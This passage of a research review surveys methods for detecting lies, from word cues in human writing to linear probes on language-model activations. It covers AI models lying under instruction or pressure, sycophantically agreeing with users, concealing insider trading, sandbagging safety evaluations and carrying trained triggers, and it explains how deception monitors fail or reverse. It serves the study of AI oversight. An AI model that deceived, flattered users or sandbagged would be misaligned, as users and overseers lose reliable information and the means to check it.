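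Some cues do seem to differ between collections. Words about thinking were more common in sincere than in deceptive accounts of people's plans (d = −0.28), but more common in false than in true single sentences (d = 0.18). Both effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. However, each person in the second collection wrote 14 sentences, and treating these as independent overstates the certainty of that result.

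The arguments about factual claims come closest to a fair test. In the later versions of the task, participants chose the claim they believed most strongly from a list of ten and explained why they believed it. They then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite claim, in random order, so the same people wrote the sincere and deceptive texts on the same subjects. Before they wrote the arguments, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing ones and said the texts would appear in a public forum. None of the more than 60 features of wording in the English texts was significantly linked to deception, and the German texts gave the same result.

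There may still have been cues too weak to detect. With 804 English texts and a correction for that many features, an effect would have to be about 0.24 to count as significant, and most of Hauch's averages for word-based cues are no larger than that. The accuracy of 53% comes from only 150 texts, so the true figure could be from about 45% to 61%. Deceptive arguments were slightly longer than sincere ones in both languages (d = 0.18 in English and 0.16 in German). Neither difference is significant after the correction, but both are in the opposite direction from the average in Hauch's meta-analysis.

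The task may also have obscured the cues. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that a liar who is trying to persuade may write just like a debater. One could object that these participants were debaters, since they had to argue both sides. But people who wrote opinions they didn't hold were in a similar position, and classifiers did detect a difference in their writing.

The researchers also asked general-purpose language models to judge the texts. Given a simple instruction, GPT-4o-mini flagged 12% of the deceptive English arguments and 13% of the sincere ones. The researchers examined another model's explanations for its mistakes and found that it often treated accurate claims as honest and inaccurate ones as dishonest. Adding examples and more detailed instructions helped little. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

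Each classifier in *UNIDECOR* learned from a single collection, so the failures to transfer don't rule out a common rule. But a common rule would also have to work on the arguments about factual claims, where even classifiers trained on the same kind of argument did little better than guessing. If such a rule exists for written text, it is probably too weak to be much use in some settings.

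## Lie directions in language models and their transfer between kinds of deception

Text classifiers use only the liar's words. Researchers with a copy of a language model can also look for a lie direction, a line through its activation space along which lies tend to score higher than honest statements. If the same direction worked for every kind of deception, it would be a common rule for detecting them all.

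Several teams have used a method that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025 in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*.

### The instruction-pair recipe

One way to look for a lie direction would be to show a model true and false sentences and see how its activations differ. But this might find a mark of falsehood instead of lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead kept the sentence the same and changed the instruction before it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reuse the method, which goes as follows:

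1. Take a few hundred true facts.
2. Present each fact to the model twice, as if it were the model's own reply. Before one copy, tell the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. Before the other, tell it to pretend to be a dishonest one.
3. Cut the last five words from the reply, so that a fact about Pluto stops at "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The model could still finish the sentence truthfully or falsely.
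4. Record the activations at one layer for the words that remain. Leave out the instruction, because it contains the answer.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction the model received.
6. To judge a new reply, score each of its tokens (words or pieces of words) along the resulting direction and average the scores.

The logistic regression in step 5 estimates

P(dishonest instruction) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

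where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and w·x is the weighted sum that every linear probe computes. The fitting procedure chooses weights that make the probability high after dishonest instructions and low after honest ones. It also penalises large weights, since with thousands of weights and a few hundred facts it could otherwise fit the training examples perfectly by chance. The weights are the lie direction.

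Both copies of a fact contain the same words, so the probe can't distinguish them by topic, length or truth. But the training data contain no lies, because each reply is a true statement cut off before it makes a claim. The probe learns how an instruction to be dishonest changes the model's activations, and only a test can show whether the same change occurs when a model lies.

### Insider trading, sandbagging and a corrected threshold

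Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe in several situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading and one where it sandbagged, deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 in such tests. This is good evidence that a direction can transfer between kinds of deception, since covering up misconduct and hiding an ability have little in common with reciting facts as a dishonest person, which is what the probe learned from.

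The detection rate at 1% false alarms was less reliable. Cooney and colleagues' correction mentioned earlier, from at least 96% to 73.2%, applies to a roleplaying test in which the model plays characters who have a reason to lie.

The threshold should have been the average score that only 1% of honest replies exceed, but the published code pooled the tokens from all the honest replies and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. For example, 98 honest replies of 100 tokens each might score around 0, and two honest replies of ten tokens each might score around 5. The two short replies supply only 0.2% of the tokens, so the threshold could be far below 5. Both would then be false alarms, making the false alarm rate 2% instead of the intended 1%.

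The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged, so the evidence for transfer still holds, but the probe is less useful in practice than it first seemed. Cooney and colleagues add that the original paper already included a warning that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly change the detection rate.

Other tests of sandbagging have been less successful. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applied a similar method to models that might be sandbagging. For a model called Oak, the probe's scores didn't rise as it sandbagged more. Scores were clearly raised for another model, Cedar, across many evaluations. But at tic-tac-toe, the probe tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered because of sandbagging, so a high score for a model as a whole doesn't guarantee that the probe will pick out its dishonest answers.

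### Liars' Bench

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains lies and honest replies from four models with public weights, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The models wrote these replies themselves, whereas the instruction-pair recipe supplies the model's reply. *Telling FIBS* (2026) counts seven settings, and describes two of them. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, describe another four:

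| Setting | What leads the model to lie | What the lie is about |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The system prompt tells it to deceive | General facts |
| Convincing game | The prompt tells it to convince the user of something | Itself, such as whether it is human |
| Harm-pressure choice | The question comes up in a harmful context, such as making a bioweapon | Facts about biosecurity and cybersecurity |
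| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The user asks about a hazardous task | Whether it knows how to do the task |
| Soft trigger | Fine-tuning to answer wrongly after a trigger, such as a male first name | The answer to a true-or-false question |
| Gender secret | Fine-tuning to keep the user's gender secret | What it has learned about the user |

The benchmark sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the hidden belief is about, which helps narrow down why a detector fails. Instructed deception and the convincing game both rely on an instruction, but the first concerns the world and the second concerns the model itself. Instructed deception and harm-pressure choice both concern facts about the world, but the reasons for lying differ. If a probe works on instructed deception but fails on harm-pressure choice, the different reason for lying may explain the failure, but so may differences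 in the questions and answer format.

Lie detectors that work in one setting often fail in another. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* notes that they fail especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. For example, a model that denies knowing the user's gender sounds honest to anyone who doesn't know how researchers trained it. Cooney and colleagues summarise the benchmark's results as near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings, for both instruction-pair probes and the detector that asks unrelated follow-up questions. In the knowledge-report setting, probes score far below chance.

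Errors in the test may explain some of these failures. Cooney and colleagues checked the question set behind harm-pressure choice and estimated that about a third of its questions might have a wrong or ambiguous answer key. In the benchmark's examples from one model, their checker's answer differed from the marked answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. They aren't sure how much this affects results. If a third of the "lies" were honest answers, even a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only about 0.83, because it could only separate that third from the honest samples by chance (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5).

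*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* trained probes on the benchmark's data and found that access to more of the model's layers did not always help the probes detect kinds of lie missing from that data.

### How much the instruction matters

Goldowsky-Dill's recipe produces a contrast by default with instructions about an honest or dishonest person, but other instructions could also produce one. Natarajan and colleagues asked whether a better pair would give a probe that worked for every kind of deception, or whether different kinds would need different pairs.

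They began by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model from Google. The probes differed in their instruction pair, the facts they learned from, the layer they used and the tokens they read. An analysis of variance then divided the differences in AUROC between probes among these choices:

| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
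| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

On either model, the instructions a probe learned from predict its performance far better than the other three choices do. But how much each choice appears to matter depends on how widely the researchers varied it. They wrote dozens of instruction pairs but tried only three layers on Gemma, all at or beyond the middle of the network. Including the first few layers might have made the choice of layer appear more important.

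Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, not the content of a statement. The small effect of the training facts is weaker support for this than it seems. Each fact appears under both instructions, so the model's representation of the fact largely cancels out when the probe compares the two copies. The choice of facts should therefore matter little, whether the probe has learned to detect intent or only the wording of the instruction.

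### Prompts for sixteen kinds of deception

The researchers then used another language model to help write instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy. For white lies, the dishonest instruction is to say something pleasant to spare feelings. For "backstab", it is to adjust claims to what the listener wants to hear, and for concealment, it is to leave out relevant context. The taxonomy mixes motives with forms of deception, so a difference between two of these probes doesn't always reflect a difference in motive.

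In every case the model's reply is still part of a simple true fact. A sentence about blue whales, for example, involves no obvious person whose feelings a lie would spare. A white-lie probe can therefore learn only how the instruction changes the model's activations, not what happens when the model has a real reason to tell a white lie.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the probes on ten datasets, including several from Liars' Bench and the MASK benchmark. The default probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. They also chose the single probe that did best on a small validation sample, and its mean was 0.721. When they picked the best of the taxonomy probes separately for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797. The gains varied a great deal:

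| Dataset | Default probe | Best taxonomy probe for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The default probe was almost perfect in the convincing game, where the prompt tells the model to deceive. On sandbagging it did little better than guessing, although the same method had exceeded 0.96 in the earlier work on Llama 3.3 70B. A direction that transfers in one model may therefore not transfer in another. On MASK's known facts, where a model has a reason to misstate something it knows, the default probe gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies more often than not.

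In one of those examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of the truth correctly scored it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the default probe partly tracks whether the model departs from the behavior expected of its role.

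The low scores come from using a direction learned on other data. When the researchers trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some linear direction in the activations therefore clearly separated lies from honest replies in those nine, though the probes may have exploited quirks of each dataset.

### Why 0.797 is an upper bound

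Natarajan and colleagues got the figure of 0.797 by running all the taxonomy probes on each dataset and keeping the best result. They call this an oracle because choosing the best probe requires already knowing which replies were lies. Somebody monitoring a real model wouldn't know which probe to use, because they wouldn't know whether its next lie would be a bluff or a partial truth.

Picking the highest-scoring probe also favors probes that scored well by chance. Suppose 16 probes are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.70, and each is tested on 100 lies and 100 honest replies. Chance would typically move each result up or down by about 0.037. If these errors were independent, the best of the 16 would score about 0.065 too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because all the probes score the same replies and their errors tend to go in the same direction. Still, it could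 account for a noticeable part of the 0.108 gain.

The researchers checked this by randomly splitting each dataset in half, choosing the best probe on one half and ranking it on the other. That probe came first again 45% of the time, while a randomly chosen probe would come first about 6% of the time. The differences between probes are therefore partly real, but this check doesn't measure how much of the gain in AUROC would remain.

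Even a reliable choice would be of limited use if it required labelled lies from the same dataset, because anyone who had them could train a probe on them directly. That probe would be close to perfect on nearly all of these datasets.

The best single probe is a fairer guide to what one direction can do, because the researchers chose it using samples that they kept out of the test. They held out 50 samples from each of three datasets, but one of the three has only 54. If they followed this rule, that dataset's test result depends on four replies, though it counts for only a tenth of each mean.

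None of these averages would be high enough for a lie alarm. If the scores for lies and for honest statements followed bell curves of equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.797 would catch about one lie in eight at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### When the kind of deception is known in advance

Natarajan and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew beforehand which probe matched each kind of deception. For each of the 16 kinds, they prompted the model to engage in that kind of deception or to avoid it, using different wording from the training instructions. The matched probe beat the default in 12 of the 16 cases. It ranked among the best three probes in eight cases, compared with the three cases expected if rankings were random.

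This is evidence that matching a probe to the kind of lie helps even when the probe is chosen in advance. It doesn't establish that a user could reach 0.797 on the ten original datasets, because the new lies came from explicit prompts for the same categories the probes were trained on. Many probes also detected several of these kinds of lies easily. For example, the matched probe scored 0.999 on evasion, but so many others did well that the researchers think the probes partly detect something shared.

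Across all the test replies, scores from the probes for white lies, forgery, exaggeration, evasion, false alarms and tricks had correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. The instructions to tell a white lie and to fabricate evidence led to almost the same direction, even though people usually do these things for quite different reasons. The probe for counterfeit sources didn't agree closely with any of the others. These results suggest a handful of directions that don't divide according to the liar's aims, rather than one universal direction or one for each motive.

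Cooney and colleagues tried training probes on these more varied instructions and evaluated them on their own test, *Varied Deception*. It uses 64 prompts that lead a model to lie about trivia through pressure, role play, direct instruction and other means. Across 31 models, the median balanced accuracy was 0.84 for the default probes and 0.81 for those trained on varied instructions. With the varied instructions, accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one Qwen model and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on another. So training on a broader range of instructions didn't produce a better general-purpose probe, but matched probes might still help.

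A median of 0.84 across 64 prompts is encouraging evidence for a common direction, but it probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers chose the layer and type of classifier using similar lies, and the honest replies followed instructions to be honest, much as in the probe's training data. The figure also combines all the prompts, so the probe could still do badly on some of the reasons for lying.

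### Fabrication, exaggeration and omission

Moustafa and colleagues tested whether the form of lie used to train a probe matters. They trained four probes, one each on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions and a mixture of the three, and compared them with a fifth trained without these examples. They tested all five on four Liars' Bench settings, using activations from two depths of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

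| Test setting | Best training data, a fifth of the way through the model | Best training data, two-thirds of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
| Gender secret | None of the added lies | None of the added lies |
| Harm-pressure choice | Fabrication | Omission |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Omission | Omission |

No form was best throughout, and the mixture never came first. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that mixing forms may blur the signal. But they did no significance tests, and if all five kinds of training data were equally good, the mixture would still have about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of never coming first in eight independent comparisons. Their result conflicts with Ying and colleagues' finding that training on many kinds of falsehood together helps, but is too weak to overturn it.

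The experiment also doesn't show whether a probe trained on omissions would catch fabrications, or the reverse, because the four test settings don't cleanly separate these forms of deception. They differ in the reason for lying and in what the belief is about.

Their comparison of depths may be more informative. On harm-pressure choice, a probe trained on direct lies scored 0.64 near the start of the model and 0.31 deeper in. Both scores came from the same replies, so a change of motive can't explain the reversal. A researcher who looked at only one depth might have reported that the probe transferred weakly, or that this kind of lie was the opposite of a direct one.

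More complicated probes did not solve the problem. A classifier that could also use products of pairs of activations had a lower average AUROC than plain logistic regression. Probes trained on each test setting did much better, reaching an AUROC of 1.00 on the convincing game and the gender secret. However, these probes used the model's activations after a follow-up question instead of during the original reply.

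### White lies and malicious lies

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) come closer to studying motive by comparing white lies, meant to help the listener, with malicious ones, meant to hurt. They also compared lies of commission, which state something false, with lies of omission.

For each comparison, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of prompts that differed in the kind of lie and found the main direction in which its activations changed. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting that direction while it wrote. When the system prompt asked for malicious lies, 56% of replies were malicious lies. Adding the malicious direction raised this to 71%, and subtracting it lowered it to 5%. When the prompt asked for white lies, 34% of replies were white lies. Steering toward white lies raised this to 44%, and steering away from them lowered it to 9%. Steering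 also worked for lies of commission and omission.

Huan and colleagues conclude that the kinds of lie are distinctly separable inside the model, which is compatible with a universal lie direction. Suppose each reply has two activations and honest replies average (0, 0). If white lies average (2, 1) and malicious lies average (2, −1), the first activation detects both kinds equally well and the second distinguishes them. If white lies instead average (0, 1) and malicious lies average (0, −1), no linear rule can give both kinds a higher average score than honest replies. The direction from malicious to white lies is the same in both cases, so we can't determine which is true by steering along it.

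One of their examples suggests that the direction may have more to do with kindness than with lying. The system prompt tells the model to respond maliciously to a user who has baked a slightly burnt, bad-tasting cake. When steered towards white lies, the model calls the cake "divine". When steered towards both malice and honesty, it calls the cake disgusting and blames the user's incompetence as a baker. The second reply is as unkind as a malicious lie, but it is roughly true that the cake is bad. Huan and colleagues could apparently adjust kindness and honesty separately, as we would expect if white and malicious lies shared a direction and differed in tone, although one example is weak evidence for this.

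They also found some transfer between aims. Steering with a direction derived from plain instructions to lie or tell the truth made a simulated salesperson more honest about a product's faults, even though the salesperson's motive for misleading was to make a sale. In one example, the unsteered model told a customer with sensitive skin that a bicycle helmet was safe for most people like her, and admitted the risk of severe reactions only later. With steering, it warned her of the risk in its first answer.

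Steering is still indirect evidence of how well a direction detects deception. Bajwa and Poesio found that for deception, the direction that detected best was not the one that steered best. A direction could therefore change a salesperson's behaviour without detecting the salesperson's lies well.

### Near-perfect transfer, and the prompt template

Petr Nyoma (2026) reports far better transfer than any of these studies. In the main probe experiment in *Rift*, a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history with an AUROC of 1.0. Every other combination of the three subjects gave the same result. Another probe, trained on English lies about capital cities, scored 1.0 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

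The subject tests used only 12 facts per subject, but the bigger problem is the prompts. Nyoma produced lies by inviting the model to play a fiction game and stay in character, and honest answers by asking the question directly. He warns that the probe may have learned to recognise this template instead of deception. The template stays the same when the subject changes from geography to history, so a probe that detected only the template would also transfer perfectly between subjects. It is also doubtful whether an answer given in an announced fiction game is a lie.

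Nyoma then changed the template to a bluffing game, in which the model has to make the user believe something false. He also tested transfer between three small models from different families. Their activations are not directly comparable, so he gave every model the same 48 neutral prompts and represented each new reply as a list of 48 similarities, measuring how closely its activations resembled that model's activations for each prompt.

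Transfer between models averaged 0.933 with the fiction game throughout and 0.821 when the format changed too. The drop suggests that the template accounted for some of the success with the fiction game, but a probe that had learned only the template should have done no better than chance in the new format. Part of the signal therefore seems common to both ways of eliciting false answers, though it could reflect something other than lying, such as the presence of a game or an instruction to say something untrue.

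Prompt length is another possible explanation, because the fiction prompts were longer than the direct questions. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with meaningless text until the lengths matched. Transfer between languages stayed at 1.0, and transfer between the Qwen and SmolLM2 models stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. But transfer from Qwen to a third model, Phi-3, fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning almost every honest answer now scored higher than the lies. Nyoma thinks the padding may have disrupted Phi-3, but leaves the matter unresolved.

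His other measure doesn't use a direction. It asks how much of a reply's pattern of activations remains after removing its eight strongest components:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Each σ is the strength of one component, ordered from strongest to weakest. Nyoma expected a model that knows the truth but says something else to have more competing patterns, and so a higher residual rank. Residual rank comes close to measuring the mismatch between belief and statement alone, which a universal cue would need to do.

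In the best test, which used the bluffing game, Nyoma compared answers in which the model tried to mislead an opponent with answers to the same questions in which it helped a teammate. Both prompts therefore described a game and were nearly equal in length. Every lie had a higher residual rank than its honest counterpart (24 of 24 pairs for one model and 11 of 11 for another). Matching the prompts this way removes the most obvious difference in template, but one prompt still asks for deception and the other for help. A prompt with conflicting demands but no request for deception might raise the residual rank just as much.

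## Lie directions that reverse, and evidence for a shared one

Probes that fail on a new kind of deception often score near 0.5, but some score well below it. Ying and colleagues found one such case, along with some of the best evidence for a shared direction. Most of their tests use Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and ten sets of statements, three of them from earlier research on insider trading, sandbagging and roleplay.

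### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Five more sets each contain true and false statements of one kind:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows if A implies B and B implies C
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, where the statement says whether an action is wrong

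For each of the first four kinds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements, made up of true claims and false versions of them. The researchers presented each statement as Llama's reply to a user who had asked for a fact. Llama didn't generate the statements, and the prompts gave it no reason to mislead anyone, so a probe trained on these sets learns to recognise falsehoods rather than lies.

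The sycophantic-lying set uses Llama's own replies. The researchers first asked it multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, adding a short biography of the user as an expert who favoured a particular answer. If Llama originally chose A but now says D because the user favours D, that counts as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same user favours A and Llama says A. Llama agrees with the user both times, so a probe can't separate the two cases by detecting agreement.

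However, some of these answers may not be lies. Someone who hears that a Stanford physics professor disagrees with them might reasonably change their mind. Llama switched answers only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it was confident, as we would expect if the expert had persuaded it. If Llama had accepted D, a probe for falsehood should not flag its answer.

For the expectation-inverted set, the researchers tell the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, as in the instruction-pair recipe, and follow this with true or false statements. Because the user expects falsehoods, the researchers label true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

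Every probe was nearly perfect on new examples from its own set. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two lying sets. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary truths and falsehoods.

### A reversed cue or reversed labels?

At 0.28, the probe gives a random true statement a higher "lie" score than a random false one 72% of the time. This could look like a cue that reverses with the user's aim, marking lies when the user wants facts and honest statements when the user wants falsehoods. But the labels reverse too:

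| Statement | What the user expects | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | A fact | Honest |
| False | A fact | Lie |
| True | A falsehood | Lie |
| False | A falsehood | Honest |

A probe that learned from the last two rows only to recognise true statements would get the first two the wrong way round. The third row isn't a lie by the definition of lying used here, because someone who tells the truth when asked to play a liar breaks the rules of the game but doesn't assert anything they believe is false.

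*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how strongly such labels can affect a score. In its experiment, a model learns a secret value of 0 or 1 and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. The true answer and the answer the model is supposed to give are therefore always the same with allies and opposite with rivals. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could have learned either answer, and the training data can't show which. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

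Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma 2 9B with rewards in this game until it lied to rivals every time. At the model's last layer, a probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have read a stored copy of the secret value given in the prompt. But the result shows a score near zero doesn't mean the model has lost or hidden the truth.

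The expectation-inverted set has a similar ambiguity. Each "lie" in it is both a true statement and a failure to do what the user asked. On ordinary statements, a probe that detected truth would score near 0, and one that detected unwanted answers would score near 1. The actual score of 0.28 is closer to 0, so the reversal seems to come mostly from the labels.

In the other direction, probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted set, which is more puzzling. They would have scored near 0 if they had simply recognised falsehood, so the instruction to be dishonest must change how the truth of a statement appears in the activations. Ying and colleagues cite *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) as showing that probes follow the answer a model has been told to give rather than the true one. In that study's tests on Gemma 2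 9B, probes were close to guessing throughout the first ten layers under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts, so any such effect must arise deeper in the model.

Even an instruction unrelated to deception can affect how well truth probes transfer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this effect when they asked a model to evaluate whether statements are correct. A fair test for a cue that reverses with the liar's aim would therefore use false statements as the lies in both settings and change only the reason for telling them.

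### One probe for every set

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, and it did about as well on each set as the best single-set probe. A common rule can exist even where rules learned in one setting fail in another, as in the earlier example with two measurements.

This common rule can't simply be a truth detector, because true statements have to score higher than false ones in the expectation-inverted set and lower in the others. Adding information about whether the instruction was dishonest wouldn't help, since a linear probe gives truth the same weight under both instructions. The probe might instead have relied on activations that mark whether a statement breaks the user's expectations, or combined quirks of the different sets.

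The probe's success on the two difficult sets is less impressive because it had trained on other examples from both. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on the same Llama model, using five sets from Liars' Bench and one set of instruction pairs. Probes trained on one set had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others. When they trained on five sets and tested on the sixth, the average rose to 0.850. Without the set in which models deny knowing something, where several directions reverse, the figures were 0.758 and 0.915. Some of the gain may come from more training examples, but this is good evidence that training on several kinds of lie helps a probe detect a kind it wasn't trained on.

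Al Zami and colleagues also tested the pooling claim with a different kind of direction, and pooling made detection worse. They had Llama play deceptive and honest characters, averaged its activations for each group, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction. The characters answered 150 questions in ten families, covering topics such as omission, evasion and claims of ignorance. The direction from all 150 questions had an average AUROC of 0.881 on the five Liars' Bench sets, compared with 0.911 for the direction from the best single family.

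This contradicts Ying and colleagues less directly than it seems to. The comparison favours the single family because it is the best of ten on the same test data. The ten families are also different role-play questions, not ten kinds of lie with their own honest comparisons. Unlike a fitted probe, a difference between averages can't give less weight to activations that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. The result still shows that adding variety doesn't automatically produce a better direction.

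### Why the weighted cosine predicts transfer

To see whether two probes have found the same thing, researchers often calculate the cosine of the angle between their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the study by Ying and colleagues, this cosine was near zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. They therefore used a weighted version, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

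weighted cosine = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together.

Suppose there are only two activations, and the probes have weights (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. But if the activations vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, the weighted cosine is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4) = 0.92. The probes rank most statements in much the same order despite their negative ordinary cosine, because their weights differ only on the second activation, which varies much less than the first.

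Llama has 8,192 activations at each layer, but most of the variation in these data lies along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights along the remaining directions have little effect on its scores but can greatly change the ordinary cosine. Across pairs of training and test sets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

This close fit is less surprising because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One probe was trained on that kind of data and separates it almost perfectly, so its scores nearly match the labels. Another probe whose scores correlate strongly with these must also separate lies from truths.

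The follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, proves this mathematically. Let d be the effect size for the first probe's scores on the test set. If lies and truths are equally common, their scores follow bell curves, and the second probe is nearly perfect, then AUROC follows from d by the formula given earlier, and

weighted cosine ≈ d/√(4 + d²)

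Both depend only on d, and they rise almost in step:

| d | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The same pattern appeared at other layers, in two smaller models, and in tasks such as guessing an author's gender, with R² always above 0.93, so it is a general property of linear probes and not specific to lying. The fit was worse, with an R² of 0.79, when the reference probe used the difference between averages.

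Al Zami and colleagues confirmed that the weighted cosine predicts transfer better than the ordinary cosine. R² was 0.67 against 0.41 for the directions from their question families, and 0.82 against 0.19 for probes trained on single sets of lies. The correlation between a probe's scores and the true labels predicted it even better, at 0.93. They point out that when the reference probe is nearly perfect, the weighted cosine is close to the detector's own effect size.

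Calculating it also requires labelled lies from the new setting, so researchers can't use it to predict that a detector will fail on an unfamiliar kind of lie. But it does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence that a model represents two kinds of lie separately.

### Erasing directions

Ying and colleagues also looked for general and specific directions by erasing them. If u is a direction of length 1 and x is a list of activations, then

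x′ = x − (x·u)u

removes everything that lies along u. They trained a probe on all the sets, erased its direction, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were perpendicular to each other and each worked well across the sets. Accuracy for the first ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading.

After also erasing directions shared by smaller groups of sets, they trained new probes on one set at a time. Most of these did well on their own set but little better than guessing on the others.

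The researchers used a second method, LEACE, to remove everything a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked on their own data, but now transferred to only some of the other kinds. For example, two kinds of truth might share one direction with a third kind and another only with each other. The pattern that best explained the results consisted mostly of directions shared by three to six datasets, rather than one direction shared by all or a separate one for each.

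The evidence for specific directions is weaker than the evidence for general ones, because a quirk in one set of statements can produce a direction that separates true from false only in that set. For example, if Gemini had tended to write longer sentences when making logical claims false, length alone could create such a direction. A quirk of Gemini's writing is less likely to explain a direction that also works on Llama's own sycophantic answers, although a probe trained on all the data can combine several unrelated quirks.

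### Steering with general and specific directions

If the general direction controls whether a model tells the truth, moving the activations along it should change the model's answers. Ying and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

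The specific directions increased the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 0.05 on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. If the model originally assigned the correct answer three times the probability of the wrong one, the ratio would become about 3.15 with a specific direction and 2.8 with the general one.

The researchers conclude that specific directions steer more effectively, which is true if the goal is to make answers more accurate. The general direction changed answers slightly more, but made them less accurate. The direction specific to sycophancy reduced accuracy even more. Steering that improved accuracy mostly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

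These questions test factual knowledge, which favours directions learned from factual statements. Nobody gave the model a reason to lie, so the experiment doesn't show whether the general direction affects lying. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones that is useful for detection but plays no part in producing answers.

### Before and after chat training

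Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces the base version, and then train it to behave as a helpful assistant, which produces the chat version. Ying and colleagues compared the two. Probes trained on factual, definitional, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 (d of about 0.9) in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 (d of about 0.4) for Llama 70B and 0.59 (d of about 0.3) for Llama 8B.

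The researchers suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, since agreeing with a mistaken user now looks less like other falsehoods inside the model. However, chat training changes many things at once. It might also make a model more likely to accept a user's expertise, in which case fewer of its changed answers would be lies. In two Qwen models, the drop appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

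### A circuit shared by sycophancy and lying

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports that sycophancy and lying use the same attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones.

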